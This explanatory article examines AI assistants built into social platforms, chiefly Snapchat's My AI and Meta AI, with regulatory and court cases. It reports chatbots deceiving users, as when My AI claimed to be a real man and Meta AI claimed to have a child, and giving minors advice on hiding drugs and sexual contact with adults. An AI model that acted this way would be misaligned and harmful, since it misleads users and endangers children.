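# AI assistants built into social platforms and the risks of deploying them there

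## How a built-in assistant differs from a standalone chatbot

A built-in assistant is an AI chatbot or answer feature that a company places inside an app or website people use for something else, such as messaging friends, scrolling a feed or searching the web. Examples include My AI on Snapchat, Meta AI on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, Grok on X, and the AI summaries above Google's search results. A standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, is a service that a person opens on purpose, in its own app or at its own web address. Both kinds often run on the same technology, but their settings differ, which strongly affects who uses them and what happens when they fail.

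*What is Meta AI?*, a guide for parents from the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, compares the standalone version of Meta AI with the one built into Meta's apps. Anyone can use the standalone version without an account, after entering a year of birth that nobody checks. The in-app version requires a Meta account and feels much like messaging an ordinary user, so a younger child may not realise that they aren't talking to a person. Internet Matters advises parents to steer children towards the standalone version, mainly to limit their time on social media. It gives no measurements to support this advice, which also has a drawback, because the in-app version requires an account to which parents can attach Meta's supervision tools.

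### Chatbots, system prompts and shared models

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. When a user asks a question, the model generates a likely continuation one fragment at a time, and the program displays it as a reply.

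The company running a chatbot places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It may give the chatbot a name and a tone, list subjects to avoid, or supply facts such as the date and the user's country. The model processes the instructions and the message together as one stretch of text. The same model can work as a terse search helper or play a flirtatious character, depending on the system prompt. A system prompt makes some replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so companies commonly add separate filters that check the model's input and output.

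Because a prompt is easy to change and a model is expensive to train, companies use one model in many products. By July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark model ran the Meta AI assistant, came with the company's new smart glasses and was open to outside developers, according to *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (Meta, 2026). Google does the same with its Gemini models. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described Gemini features in Search, Maps, YouTube and Docs as well as in the standalone Gemini app.

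Laboratory tests of the model that a built-in assistant shares with a standalone chatbot measure only part of the assistant's safety. The rest depends on the prompt, the filters, the surrounding app and the people who use it. Deployment risk is the harm expected from releasing a model to particular people in a particular setting, as distinct from what the model can do in a test. For example, the same answer about dieting may be harmless to an adult comparing recipes but dangerous to a fourteen-year-old with an eating disorder.

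### Where platforms put assistants

Snapchat pins My AI to the top of the chat list, above the user's friends. An assistant placed there looks like another contact, and users see it every time they open the list.

Platforms also often put the assistant in the search bar. The eSafety Commissioner's *Meta AI*, a public guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, describes a blue ring in Meta's apps beside the words "Ask Meta AI or search". The guide dates from when the assistant ran on an older model, Llama 3. On WhatsApp, people searched for old messages in the same box that opened a conversation with the assistant, so they could start one unintentionally.

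In a group chat, one member can call the assistant by name, and everyone in the group sees the reply. On X, a user can tag Grok under someone's post, and the answer appears in the thread, where anyone can read it, including the post's author, who may not have wanted it.

Some assistants on social platforms have profiles. A companion character is a chatbot with a name and personality, designed or used for friendship or romance. Meta's AI Studio lets users create their own characters. Internet Matters warns that making a chatbot look like a regular Instagram account blurs the line between an AI and a real person.

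An AI assistant built into a search engine may not hold a conversation at all. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are model-written summaries that appear above the links. A person enters an ordinary search query and receives a written answer along with the list of pages.

Platforms keep adding assistants in new places. Google has put an "Ask" feature on YouTube's video pages, and more than 140 million people used it in June 2026, according to Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). On WhatsApp and Messenger, a customer who writes to a shop may get an answer from the shop's AI agent. Meta reported that over a million businesses a week were using such agents to talk to customers or complete sales.

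### Five questions about placement

Placement can change at least five things. Whether it does, and whether for better or worse, has to be settled case by case.

1. Who is exposed? A standalone chatbot attracts people who went looking for one. A built-in assistant reaches whoever was already on the platform, particularly under default placement, which means showing a feature to every user unless they remove it, where removal is possible. It is not always possible: the eSafety Commissioner told Australians that they could mute chats with Meta AI but could not turn it off. If the platform has many children, so may the assistant, and much then depends on age assurance, a term for any method of establishing a user's age, from a stated birth date to estimation from behaviour or an identity check. Children use standalone chatbots too, so the comparison needs numbers on both sides.

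2. Who starts the contact? An unsolicited interaction is contact with an AI that the user did not start or ask for. A summary above search results fits the definition easily. A pinned chatbot that waits for a message does not, though its position is a standing invitation. The customer who writes to a shop and gets a model falls somewhere in between, having started a conversation but not one with an AI.

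3. What does the platform already know about the user? A social network may hold a person's age, friends, location and years of activity before the first message to the assistant. The company could use that record to give a known fourteen-year-old stricter answers. It could also use it to make the assistant more persuasive or harder to leave. Information can flow the other way as well: people who use Muse, Meta's new personal agent, will be able to connect it to the selection of posts and advertisements they see across the company's apps, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Standalone chatbots are no longer strangers to their users, however. Google's Gemini app has a feature that draws up a morning digest from the user's inbox and calendar.

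4. Who else sees the output? In a private chat a bad answer reaches one person. In a group it reaches the group, and in a public thread it may reach millions, among them the person it is about. A false accusation or a sexualised picture does more damage in front of an audience. The audience can also notice the failure and complain, which nobody does about a private chat unless the user comes forward.

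5. Who can monitor it? The company usually can, unless it has given up the ability. End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, so the company carrying it cannot. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta also introduced an incognito mode, on WhatsApp and in the separate Meta AI app, for conversations with the assistant that Meta itself cannot see. Parents get a partial view: Internet Matters explains that Meta's tools show them the topics a teenager has raised, without the exact messages. Outsiders often rely on test accounts, which journalists, researchers or officials set up to see how a system treats a certain kind of user. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act adds the systemic risk assessment, a yearly report in which very large platforms must identify the risks of their services.

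### Total risk and risk per user

People who disagree about whether built-in assistants are dangerous are sometimes talking about two different quantities. A worked example with fictitious figures shows the difference between them.

Suppose a platform with 1 billion users adds an assistant, and 30% of them use it, each holding five conversations a month. A standalone chatbot has 20 million users, who each hold twenty conversations a month. Suppose both fail severely, such as by encouraging a suicidal person to act on their thoughts, once in every million conversations.

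| Invented figures, per month | Built-in assistant | Standalone chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 million | 20 million |
| Conversations per user | 5 | 20 |
| Total conversations | 1.5 billion | 400 million |
| Severe failures | 1,500 | 400 |
| Severe failures per million users | 5 | 20 |

The number of failures is the number of users times conversations per user times the failure rate per conversation. Risk per user leaves out the number of users. The built-in assistant produces almost four times as many failures, but a user of the standalone chatbot runs four times the risk because they talk to it four times as often. A health ministry planning for emergencies would care about the 1,500. A parent choosing between the two for one child would look at the last row, assuming the child would use each as much as its average user does.

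Neither result holds for all built-in assistants and standalone chatbots. The example assumes a standalone chatbot with 20 million users, but some have far more. Alphabet's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). With that many users and the other assumptions unchanged, the standalone chatbot would cause 20,000 failures a month.

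The weakest assumption is the single failure rate. Conversations with children or people in a mental-health crisis may go badly wrong far more often than requests for a recipe. Suppose the rate is ten per million for minors and one per million for adults, and that minors make up 10% of the built-in assistant's users but 2% of the standalone chatbot's. The built-in assistant then causes 2,850 severe failures a month, more than half of them (1,500) affecting minors. The standalone chatbot causes 472, of which 80 affect minors. The standalone chatbot's risk per user is now about two and a half times the built-in assistant's, down from four times. An individual minor is still safer on the built-in assistant, but only because the example assumes minors talk to it a quarter as often. That advantage would disappear if the built-in assistant's failure rate per conversation were more than four times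 the standalone chatbot's for both minors and adults.

Averages also don't show how many people use the chatbot heavily. An average of twenty conversations a month could mean that twenty million people each use it moderately, or that a few talk to it all night while many barely open it. If models fail worst in long, intimate conversations, the number of conversations is a poor measure of exposure.

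The arithmetic also gives every failure the same weight and counts only harm to the user. A picture that humiliates a stranger in a public thread harms someone who may never have used the assistant and so isn't counted in the table. The table also doesn't show what people would have done without the built-in assistant. Some of the 300 million would have used a standalone chatbot and faced some of the same risk anyway. The platform added the whole risk only for people who would otherwise never have talked to an AI.

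### How many people the built-in assistants reach

Google has published the largest figures. In May 2026 Pichai said AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, had over 1 billion. The two audiences surely overlap, so the figures can't be added together. By July Google had combined the features into one search experience. "Users" also includes people who looked something up and found a summary on the page.

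Meta reported that Meta AI had 500 million monthly users in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A year later the total was more than 1 billion, according to the marketing news site PPC Land's coverage of the results presented in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) on 29 October. Meta has since reported growth but no new total. In July 2026 it said that the number of people using the assistant each day had risen 60% since it was rebuilt around Muse Spark, and that most people used it on WhatsApp. In October Meta added that use per person had more than doubled since April. The assistant can draw users from a much larger group, the 3.64 billion people who use the company's apps each day.

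Meta's October figures also allow a rough comparison with its Muse personal agent, which people must set up for themselves. Muse gained just over 10 million users in the United States and Canada in its first six weeks, and Meta considered it one of its most successful launches ever. The comparison is uneven because the built-in assistant has had years of worldwide distribution, but the gap in users gives some idea of how many more people an assistant can reach from inside existing apps.

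Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel (2026), wrote in *15 Years at Snap Inc* in September that 971 million people used Snapchat monthly in the second quarter and 493 million used it daily. Those people are the potential audience for My AI, the app's built-in chatbot, but Snap appears to have released no recent count of how many of them write to it.

The number of people who use Grok on X is even harder to estimate, since there seems to be no current company figure. The closest thing to an upper limit comes from Meta, which has an interest in the comparison because it owns Threads, a rival to X. Meta said in July 2026 that Threads had passed 500 million monthly users, and in October that Threads had overtaken X, which would put X's monthly audience below that of Threads. Even a count of the people who ask Grok questions would miss those who only read its replies under other people's posts.

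## Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot pinned to the top of the chat list

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began to consider a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, the paid version of the app, on 27 February, eight weeks later at most, and to all other users on 19 April, seven weeks after that. These dates come from *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a report by Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on its investigation of the chatbot.

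### Early users and the pinned position

Snap sometimes gives new features to Snapchat+ subscribers first, to see how its most engaged users receive them. Subscribers were a poor test group for a chatbot that might give children unsuitable answers. In March 2023, according to the ICO, about 25.5% of the British subscribers active on an average day were aged 13 to 17. That age group made up about 35.5% of the people in Britain who used My AI on an average day between 1 March and 18 April. These percentages imply that a teenage subscriber was roughly 60% more likely than an adult one to use the chatbot on a given day.

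After the general release, My AI's audience looked much like Snapchat's. Teenagers made up about 13% of the people in Britain who used the chatbot in April 2023, and about 14.5% of the app's daily British users a year later. The comparison is loose because the chatbot figure is monthly and includes anyone who tried it once. Teenagers' share of the chatbot's users had fallen with the release, but their number almost certainly rose, because Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain in May 2023, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), and only a minority of them were paying subscribers.

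The pinned position probably accounts for much of My AI's use. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Snap, the company switched My AI on automatically for every user and placed it above their human friends. Utah says users cannot remove it from the app, although Snap now lets them unpin it and clear their conversations. The state calls this arrangement a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people into using a feature. It also cites a 2023 estimate from Microsoft's advertising business that 150 million people had sent My AI nearly 10 billion messages, an average of about 65 each.

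### What Snap built around OpenAI's model

When the ICO investigated, My AI ran on a GPT model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Snap accessed the model through OpenAI's interface for outside developers and added its own software layers before and after the model.

When a user wrote to My AI, Snap sent the message to OpenAI along with some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user was a teenager, the user's city if the app had access to location, and Snap's standing instructions. Snap then checked the model's reply against a list of terms and, if it found a match, showed an error message instead. Messages on certain subjects triggered a prepared response with vetted information and self-help resources. Other software scanned any pictures the user sent.

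Filtering by a list of terms is a weak defence against the failures that later embarrassed Snap. Advice to light candles and put on music contains no words a filter would block, even when the person asking is a child planning to meet an adult. Protection therefore has to come from the model, its instructions and the information about the user's age.

Snap's information about users' ages was fairly crude. In July 2023 the company told the ICO that it passed on whether the age in the user's profile was between 13 and 17. By November it described a label for users under 18, based on the lower of the user's declared age and the age Snap had inferred. Using the lower age helps identify a fourteen-year-old who signed up as an adult, provided Snap's inference is right. But a single label for everyone under 18 still doesn't let the model distinguish a thirteen-year-old from a seventeen-year-old.

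Snapchat made its name with messages that vanish after the recipient views them, but My AI kept more than users might have expected. Snap summarised people's conversations with the chatbot into "memories" that shaped later replies. It also looked for signs that a user wanted to buy something. When it found them, it sent Microsoft the message, the user's age group and an identifying number, and Microsoft produced an advertisement to appear inside the reply.

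Utah complains that My AI receives location data even when a user has turned on Ghost Mode, the Snapchat setting that hides their location from friends. Snap doesn't deny this. It explains on a support page that Ghost Mode limits sharing with friends, not with the app, and it told the ICO that My AI used only the city or region. The dispute is mostly about whether a teenager could have been expected to know this. Utah says nothing in the app linked to the support page.

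### The test accounts of 2023

On 14 March 2023, two weeks after the release to subscribers, the Washington Post published an article by its technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler about conversations between My AI and accounts posing as teenagers. According to Utah's lawyers, My AI told a user posing as a fifteen-year-old how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. It gave another, posing as a thirteen-year-old who planned to have sex with an adult, suggestions that included "setting the mood with candles or music". The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, ran the second conversation, and Fowler verified it.

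West Virginia sued Snap in November 2026, relying on the same reporting. *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small website that follows AI litigation, summarises the state's version, in which the girl was 12 and the man 31. The state also cites reported tests in which My AI denied being an AI, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old.

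These tests used the finished product, with Snap's instructions and filters in place, and consisted of a handful of conversations that adults steered towards dangerous subjects. They show that My AI could give such answers, including to someone who had stated a young age, but not how often it did so with real children. Journalists didn't have the conversations needed to work that out, though Snap did.

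According to Utah, Snap publicly treated the results as normal for experimental technology. Five weeks after the article appeared, Snap released My AI to everyone.

Snap made other changes besides the new age label. In February 2024, it told the ICO that it had revised its privacy policy, its Family Centre tools for parents, and the notice people see when they first open My AI. That month, its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that Snap had programmed the chatbot to take a user's age group into account.

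In August 2023, My AI posted a Story (a picture or clip that stays up for a day) and stopped answering messages. The Story showed about a second of what looked like a wall and ceiling, and some users wondered whether the chatbot had photographed their homes. Snap blamed a temporary outage. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the alarm makes sense because a Story on Snapchat normally shows something a friend has photographed or filmed. If the chatbot had been on its own website, the same fault would have looked like a broken page.

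### The Information Commissioner's case

The British case was about whether Snap had properly thought through the risks before launching. Under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses people's data in a way that is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The law requires four things in the document:

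- a systematic description of what the organisation will do with the data and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures planned to deal with those risks

If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain without such measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead.

Snap asked to meet the ICO in March 2023 and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the chatbot had reached every user in Britain. When officials asked informally for the impact assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO then formally demanded it, and by early June the ICO had four versions, the first dated 24 February, three days before the release to subscribers. Snap had initially redacted some of them.

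On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, proposing to bar the company from using British users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment. In practice, Snap would have had to switch the chatbot off in Britain. The regulator stressed that its findings were provisional.

It had found fault with all four required parts. The description of the processing was too thin and did not adequately explain, for example, how Snap used personal data or OpenAI's technology to show advertisements. Snap had not considered how generative AI changed the data it collected, even though people tell a chatbot things they would not enter in a form, including details of their health and sex lives, which the law protects more strictly. It had not assessed the risks of targeting 13-to-17-year-olds for marketing, or the risk that users would not understand what was happening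 to their data, and it had not set out measures to address the greater risks to teenagers. Snap had also removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential and sensitive information with My AI without explaining why.

In each of the first four versions, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as probable and significant. It marked the risk remaining after its safeguards as high and recorded that risk as accepted. Taken literally, this meant that Snap had identified a high risk to children and launched without the consultation that the law requires.

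Snap said that the entry was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium at meetings just before the launch, but that someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed as the text passed from version to version. The ICO pointed out that Snap had also called its process careful and rigorous, and that the error had gone uncorrected four times. It nevertheless accepted the explanation and found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. That clears Snap of knowingly accepting a high risk to children, but it also suggests that the company's checks were poor, since by Snap's own account the entry that should have delayed the launch was wrong for at least three months.

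On 22 November 2023 Snap submitted a fifth assessment, which was much more detailed than the earlier ones and assessed the risks to teenagers separately. In its decision of 21 May 2024 the ICO concluded that this version met the legal requirements, and it dropped the proposed order.

The regulator decided that Snap complied as of 22 November, nearly nine months after the first release, but expressly made no finding on whether My AI complied with data-protection law more generally. It never turned its provisional criticism of the pre-launch assessment into a final finding that Snap had broken the law, nor did it find that the first assessment had been good enough. The quality of the chatbot's advice to children was never at issue. My AI remained available to British users throughout. In announcing the end of the case, the ICO (2024) called it a "warning shot for industry" and told companies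 to assess risks before bringing products to market.

### The FTC's unpublished complaint

The next official action came on 16 January 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, which could then decide whether to take Snap to court. The FTC's three-paragraph *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) traces the investigation to a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement with the agency, and refers to "allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". The FTC said it had found reason to believe that Snap was violating the law or was about to, which is the threshold for bringing a case, not a ruling that Snap had broken the law.

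The FTC did not publish the complaint or describe the harm. It doesn't normally announce referrals, but said that announcing this one was in the public interest. Snap's shares closed 5.2% lower that day, as Ward and Chiacu reported in *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot*.

The three Democratic commissioners approved the referral at a closed meeting that the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, did not attend, according to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*. Both Republicans published statements opposing it. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called the meeting "farcical". He argued that the complaint misread the section of the FTC Act that bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and that it conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He said he couldn't explain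 his reasons in detail while the complaint was secret, and promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it.

If a court accepts the free-speech objection and treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech, the government will struggle to punish a company for what those replies contain. A claim that Snap misled parents about safety would be easier to pursue, because the Constitution gives much less protection to false commercial statements. Without seeing the complaint, nobody outside the government and the company can tell which kind of claim the FTC had in mind.

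Snap's answer was similar to Ferguson's. In the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*, a spokesperson said that the complaint was based on inaccuracies, lacked concrete evidence and failed to identify "any tangible harm". The company also objected that a divided commission had acted on the administration's last day. The administration had four days left, but the incoming president, Donald Trump, had already chosen Ferguson to lead the agency.

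The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint. The FTC kept some interest in the subject under Ferguson, and in September 2025 it ordered Snap and other chatbot companies to supply information about their chatbots' effects on children.

### The state lawsuits

Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025. Most of the case concerns other parts of Snapchat, such as disappearing messages, drug sales and sexual extortion. It also accuses Snap of misleading people about My AI's safety, testing the chatbot for an unusually short time and failing to tell users where their conversations went. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection says neither the sign-up page nor the pop-ups mentioned OpenAI, and that users could learn of its role only from a support page.

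Utah also ran its own tests. In one, the user of a test account told My AI that she was 12, below Snapchat's minimum age of 13, and then that she was really 8. The chatbot continued the conversation and asked what she liked to do for fun. Early in the conversation, My AI had said it had no age on file for her. This seems to contradict Snap's statement that it gives the chatbot the user's age group, but a chatbot's description of its own inputs is poor evidence of what they are.

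Another account posed as a fifteen-year-old who wanted to flirt with her adult Spanish teacher. My AI suggested asking him to meet outside school. When the tester asked how to push the boundaries, it suggested a sexual remark, then reminded her to put her own comfort first. It also gave advice on how to conceive to accounts that listed their ages as 10 and 12.

Utah's tests have the same limits as those of 2023, since investigators chose the subjects and pressed the chatbot for more. They are still important because investigators got similar answers even though Snap had changed its safeguards after the Post's article. Utah's complaint doesn't date every conversation, but it describes the problem as continuing and places its test of the first-use warning within the previous four months. In that test, restarting the app was enough to get past the warning without accepting it.

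A less heavily redacted version of the complaint appeared in July 2025. News From The States' *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025) describes internal messages in which senior engineering managers called the My AI rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees also warned that users could trick the chatbot into saying almost anything. These messages may be stronger evidence than the test conversations, because they bear on what Snap knew when it released the product. For now the public has only the extracts the state selected, and a court may read them differently in context.

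Snap replied that it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since April 2023 and continued to monitor it. It accused Utah of using the lawsuit to impose age checks that a federal court had blocked the state from requiring by law. Snap also sued in federal court to stop Utah's case, but Judge Jill Parrish dismissed the suit in March 2026, declining to interfere with the state proceedings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). She found that Utah had not sued in bad faith, as MLex reported in *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026). Her ruling did not decide whether the allegations about My AI are true.

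West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Like Utah, it accuses the company of releasing My AI to minors without adequate testing, and of telling users that it didn't share private communications with service providers while sending children's conversations to OpenAI. Much of the state's evidence about the chatbot's answers comes from the 2023 reporting that Utah had already used, so the second lawsuit is not a second set of test results. The two deaths at the centre of the state's announcement followed contact with human predators on Snapchat, and Bot Mutiny's account of the case includes no claim that My AI played a part in either.

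Other states have sued Snap over child safety more broadly. The Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach sues Snapchat for deceptive practices that harm children* (2025) announced a lawsuit accusing the company of presenting the platform as safe for teenagers, and Pennsylvania has sued over compulsive use.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether My AI harmed children or whether Snap misled their parents about it. West Virginia is asking for civil penalties and court-ordered safety changes. If West Virginia or Utah wins, a court could make Snap change the chatbot, which neither the ICO nor the FTC has done.

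## Meta AI in search bars, group chats and inboxes

Meta has spread its AI across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, whereas Snap gave its chatbot one conspicuous place in one app. People can run into Meta's AI in at least four ways without looking for it. They may open it by mistake while searching for something else. It may answer a question they meant for other people. A chatbot they once talked to may message them again. They may also come across an AI character's profile that looks like another member's. These encounters differ in how much the user did to bring them about and how easily the user can refuse them.

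### Opening the assistant by mistake

In March 2025 Meta began adding a circular icon in shifting colours to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries, which opens a chat with Meta AI when tapped. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), described the change that July in a decision opening a case against Meta. Users had not asked for the assistant, but Meta installed it for a growing number of them and placed it prominently on the main screen. In Italy, Meta offered the assistant at its own web address only later.

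Meta also put the words "Ask Meta AI" inside WhatsApp's search bar, where users could type a question or choose a suggested one. Instagram's messaging screen had a similar prompt, which resembled the combined search and question box that Australia's eSafety Commissioner described in Meta's apps. Someone searching for an old message about a biopsy could accidentally send the word "biopsy" to Meta AI.

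In July 2025 the AGCM found that users had no way to delete the Meta AI icon or remove the assistant from WhatsApp's search bar. A person who preferred ChatGPT could add it to WhatsApp as a contact, but Meta's icon would remain. Leaving WhatsApp was hardly an alternative, because a person can only switch messaging apps if the people they write to switch as well. About 90% of Italians used WhatsApp every month, according to survey figures in the AGCM's decision, nearly twice the share who used Messenger or Telegram.

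Opening a chatbot by accident does little harm, since the user can close it, but it matters more when a curious child stays and starts typing. Accidental opens also make Meta's user figures harder to interpret. Depending on how the company counts, its total of more than a billion monthly users may include some who only opened the chatbot by mistake.

### An AI reply to a question for other parents

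In April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group with tens of thousands of members asked whether anyone with a "2e" child had experience of New York City's programmes for gifted pupils. The term is short for "twice exceptional" and means both academically gifted and disabled. Meta AI posted an answer that included the words "I have a child who is also 2e" and described a particular school. It eventually posted an apology stating that it had no "personal experiences or children". The technology news site 404 Media first reported the exchange in *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*.

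Meta AI gave a similar reply in a Facebook group near Boston where people swap unwanted belongings. According to Discover Magazine, it offered a member looking for certain items a "gently used" Canon camera and an almost new air conditioner, neither of which existed.

The AI could reply in the parents' group without being called if a member's question had gone unanswered for an hour, under a rule that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2024). This rule sends the AI to the wrong questions. In a group of tens of thousands, members will often answer an easy question within the hour. The questions left over tend to need an unusual experience that few members, and no language model, have had. An hour is also a short wait for a question posted at midnight.

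The model most likely invented the child because language models generate plausible continuations of text. The post asked whether anyone had experience with a 2e child, and people who answer such posts usually begin by mentioning their own. A model will tend to begin the same way unless its instructions or training prevent it. Meta could tell the model never to claim a family, but the model would still be answering a request for first-hand accounts without any first-hand experience.

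The false offer of an air conditioner might waste somebody's afternoon, but the school advice could have influenced where a disabled child spent several years. The advice was also more persuasive because it appeared to come from another parent, and parents ask each other about schools to learn what the official descriptions leave out. The whole group could see the reply, so other members at least had a chance to spot the problem.

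Willison called the feature "absolute grade A slop" and the parents' group reply "inexcusable". Some questions never get an answer, and an AI could usefully link to the school district's admissions page. But Meta could have provided that benefit by showing the draft privately to the person who asked and letting them decide whether to post it. The two cases show that the rule could produce false testimony, but not how often it did. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has a record of the parents' group reply, but it draws on the same press coverage.

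In a WhatsApp group chat, a member has to prompt the assistant, so at least one person there wants the answer. In policy text that the AGCM quoted, Meta said it did not train its AI on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat chose to share them with the AI. One member could therefore decide for everyone and share messages that others had written, which also affects how much privacy WhatsApp's encryption gives a group.

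### Chatbots that write first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents about Project Omni, Meta's work on chatbots that would contact people without waiting for a new message. Meta was working with Alignerr, a company that supplies workers to label and correct AI training data. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* explained that the chatbots were characters people had made in AI Studio.

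Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages from its AI characters. According to the technology site The Decoder, a character could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it could send only one follow-up. The message could refer to earlier conversations. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduced a sample message for a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". In it, the character wished the user "a harmonious day", asked about new favourite soundtracks or composers, and offered suggestions for a film night.

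The documents gave a generic reason, to "provide value for users". Alignerr's guidelines also had the commercial aim of bringing people back to the apps and keeping them there, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) described as boosting re-engagement and retention. A reminder that the user welcomes serves both aims, but they conflict when the user stopped talking because they had had enough.

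The five-message threshold doesn't separate these cases well. Meeting it shows that a user took part in a conversation, but a user can send five messages in two minutes, and some may be complaints. A character could instead ask whether the user wants to hear from it again, and send nothing if the answer is no. The limit of one follow-up is a better safeguard because it stops a character from pestering someone who ignores it. But if Meta applied the limit to each character separately, a person who had tried ten characters could still receive ten messages.

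The threshold also directs messages towards the people who use characters most, including some who treat one as a romantic partner. A lonely person might welcome a friendly note, but it might also draw them back into a habit they were trying to break. Retention would rise in both cases, so a company that judged the feature by retention could not tell the two apart.

Follow-up messages that draw on the assistant's memory can also expose private information. A message about film music is harmless, but one about a pregnancy or a plan to leave a husband could be dangerous if the wrong person saw it arrive. An ordinary chatbot shows such things only when the user opens it, so the user can choose when they appear.

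### AI accounts that looked like members

In 2023, Meta launched a group of AI characters with their own Instagram and Facebook profiles. The profile of one, Liv, read "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The characters had all stopped posting about ten months before they became notorious, after users "almost universally ignored them", according to 404 Media, quoted in Willison (2025).

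Meta's AI accounts drew attention again when the company described plans for many more of them. Connor Hayes, its vice-president of product for generative AI, expected them to have "bios and profile pictures" and to create and share their own content. GZERO Media reported that the plan was part of an effort to make Meta's platforms "more entertaining and engaging". People then looked for existing AI accounts and found Liv.

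On 3 January 2025 Meta removed the profiles of Liv and 27 other characters. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reported that some Instagram users had been unable to block, restrict or report the accounts. Blocking normally lets a member of a social network refuse contact with another without anyone's permission. Members lose that choice when an account looks like a member's but cannot be blocked.

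Journalists had interviewed the characters before they disappeared. Liv told a Washington Post columnist that none of its creators were Black. Another character, "Grandpa Brian", told a CNN reporter that its "grandfatherly love" resembled the tactics of cult leaders and that it had first appeared in 2020, in an exchange republished by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025). Axios dates the characters to 2023. The CNN reporter called Brian "hardly a reliable narrator", and the same caution applies to Liv. A language model doesn't remember its own development, so it can invent an answer when asked who built it or why, just as Meta AI invented a child. The interviews therefore reveal little about the people who made the characters, though they are good evidence that the characters gave users unreliable accounts of what they were.

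The 28 neglected profiles reached few people, and Meta lost little by removing them. Hayes's plan would carry more risk. If AI accounts became common, users could no longer assume that a stranger in the comments was a person, which would matter even to people who never talk to a chatbot. According to Axios, Meta still intended to bring more AI-generated content to its platforms.

### Private chats in a public feed

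Meta released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025. It included a public feed called Discover, which the company described as "A place to share and explore how others are using AI" (The Week, India, 2025). By June people were reading strangers' confessions, medical questions and legal troubles there. Many of those users apparently did not know their posts were public. They had pressed a Share button, and some seemed to think it saved the chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025).

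City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta’s new AI app* reported Meta's defence that conversations were private by default, so a chat reached the feed only if the user took some action. But people can only consent to publication if they understand that they are publishing. "Share" usually means showing something to an audience on a social network, but on a phone it often means sending it to one friend or saving it to another app. The Meta AI app looked like a private conversation, so few people would expect "share" to mean showing their chat to an audience.

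The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition from the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked Meta to use phones' standard sharing menu so that people would understand when they were posting publicly. It also asked Meta to notify everyone who had shared a chat and explain how to delete it permanently. Notification would have helped the people most at risk, who wouldn't think to delete a post they didn't know existed.

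A later 404 Media article, *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users*, quoted a Business Insider journalist who called the feed the "saddest place on the internet". None of this coverage gives a reliable count of accidental posts. Reporters picked out the most painful ones, and other users may have shared recipes and pictures on purpose.

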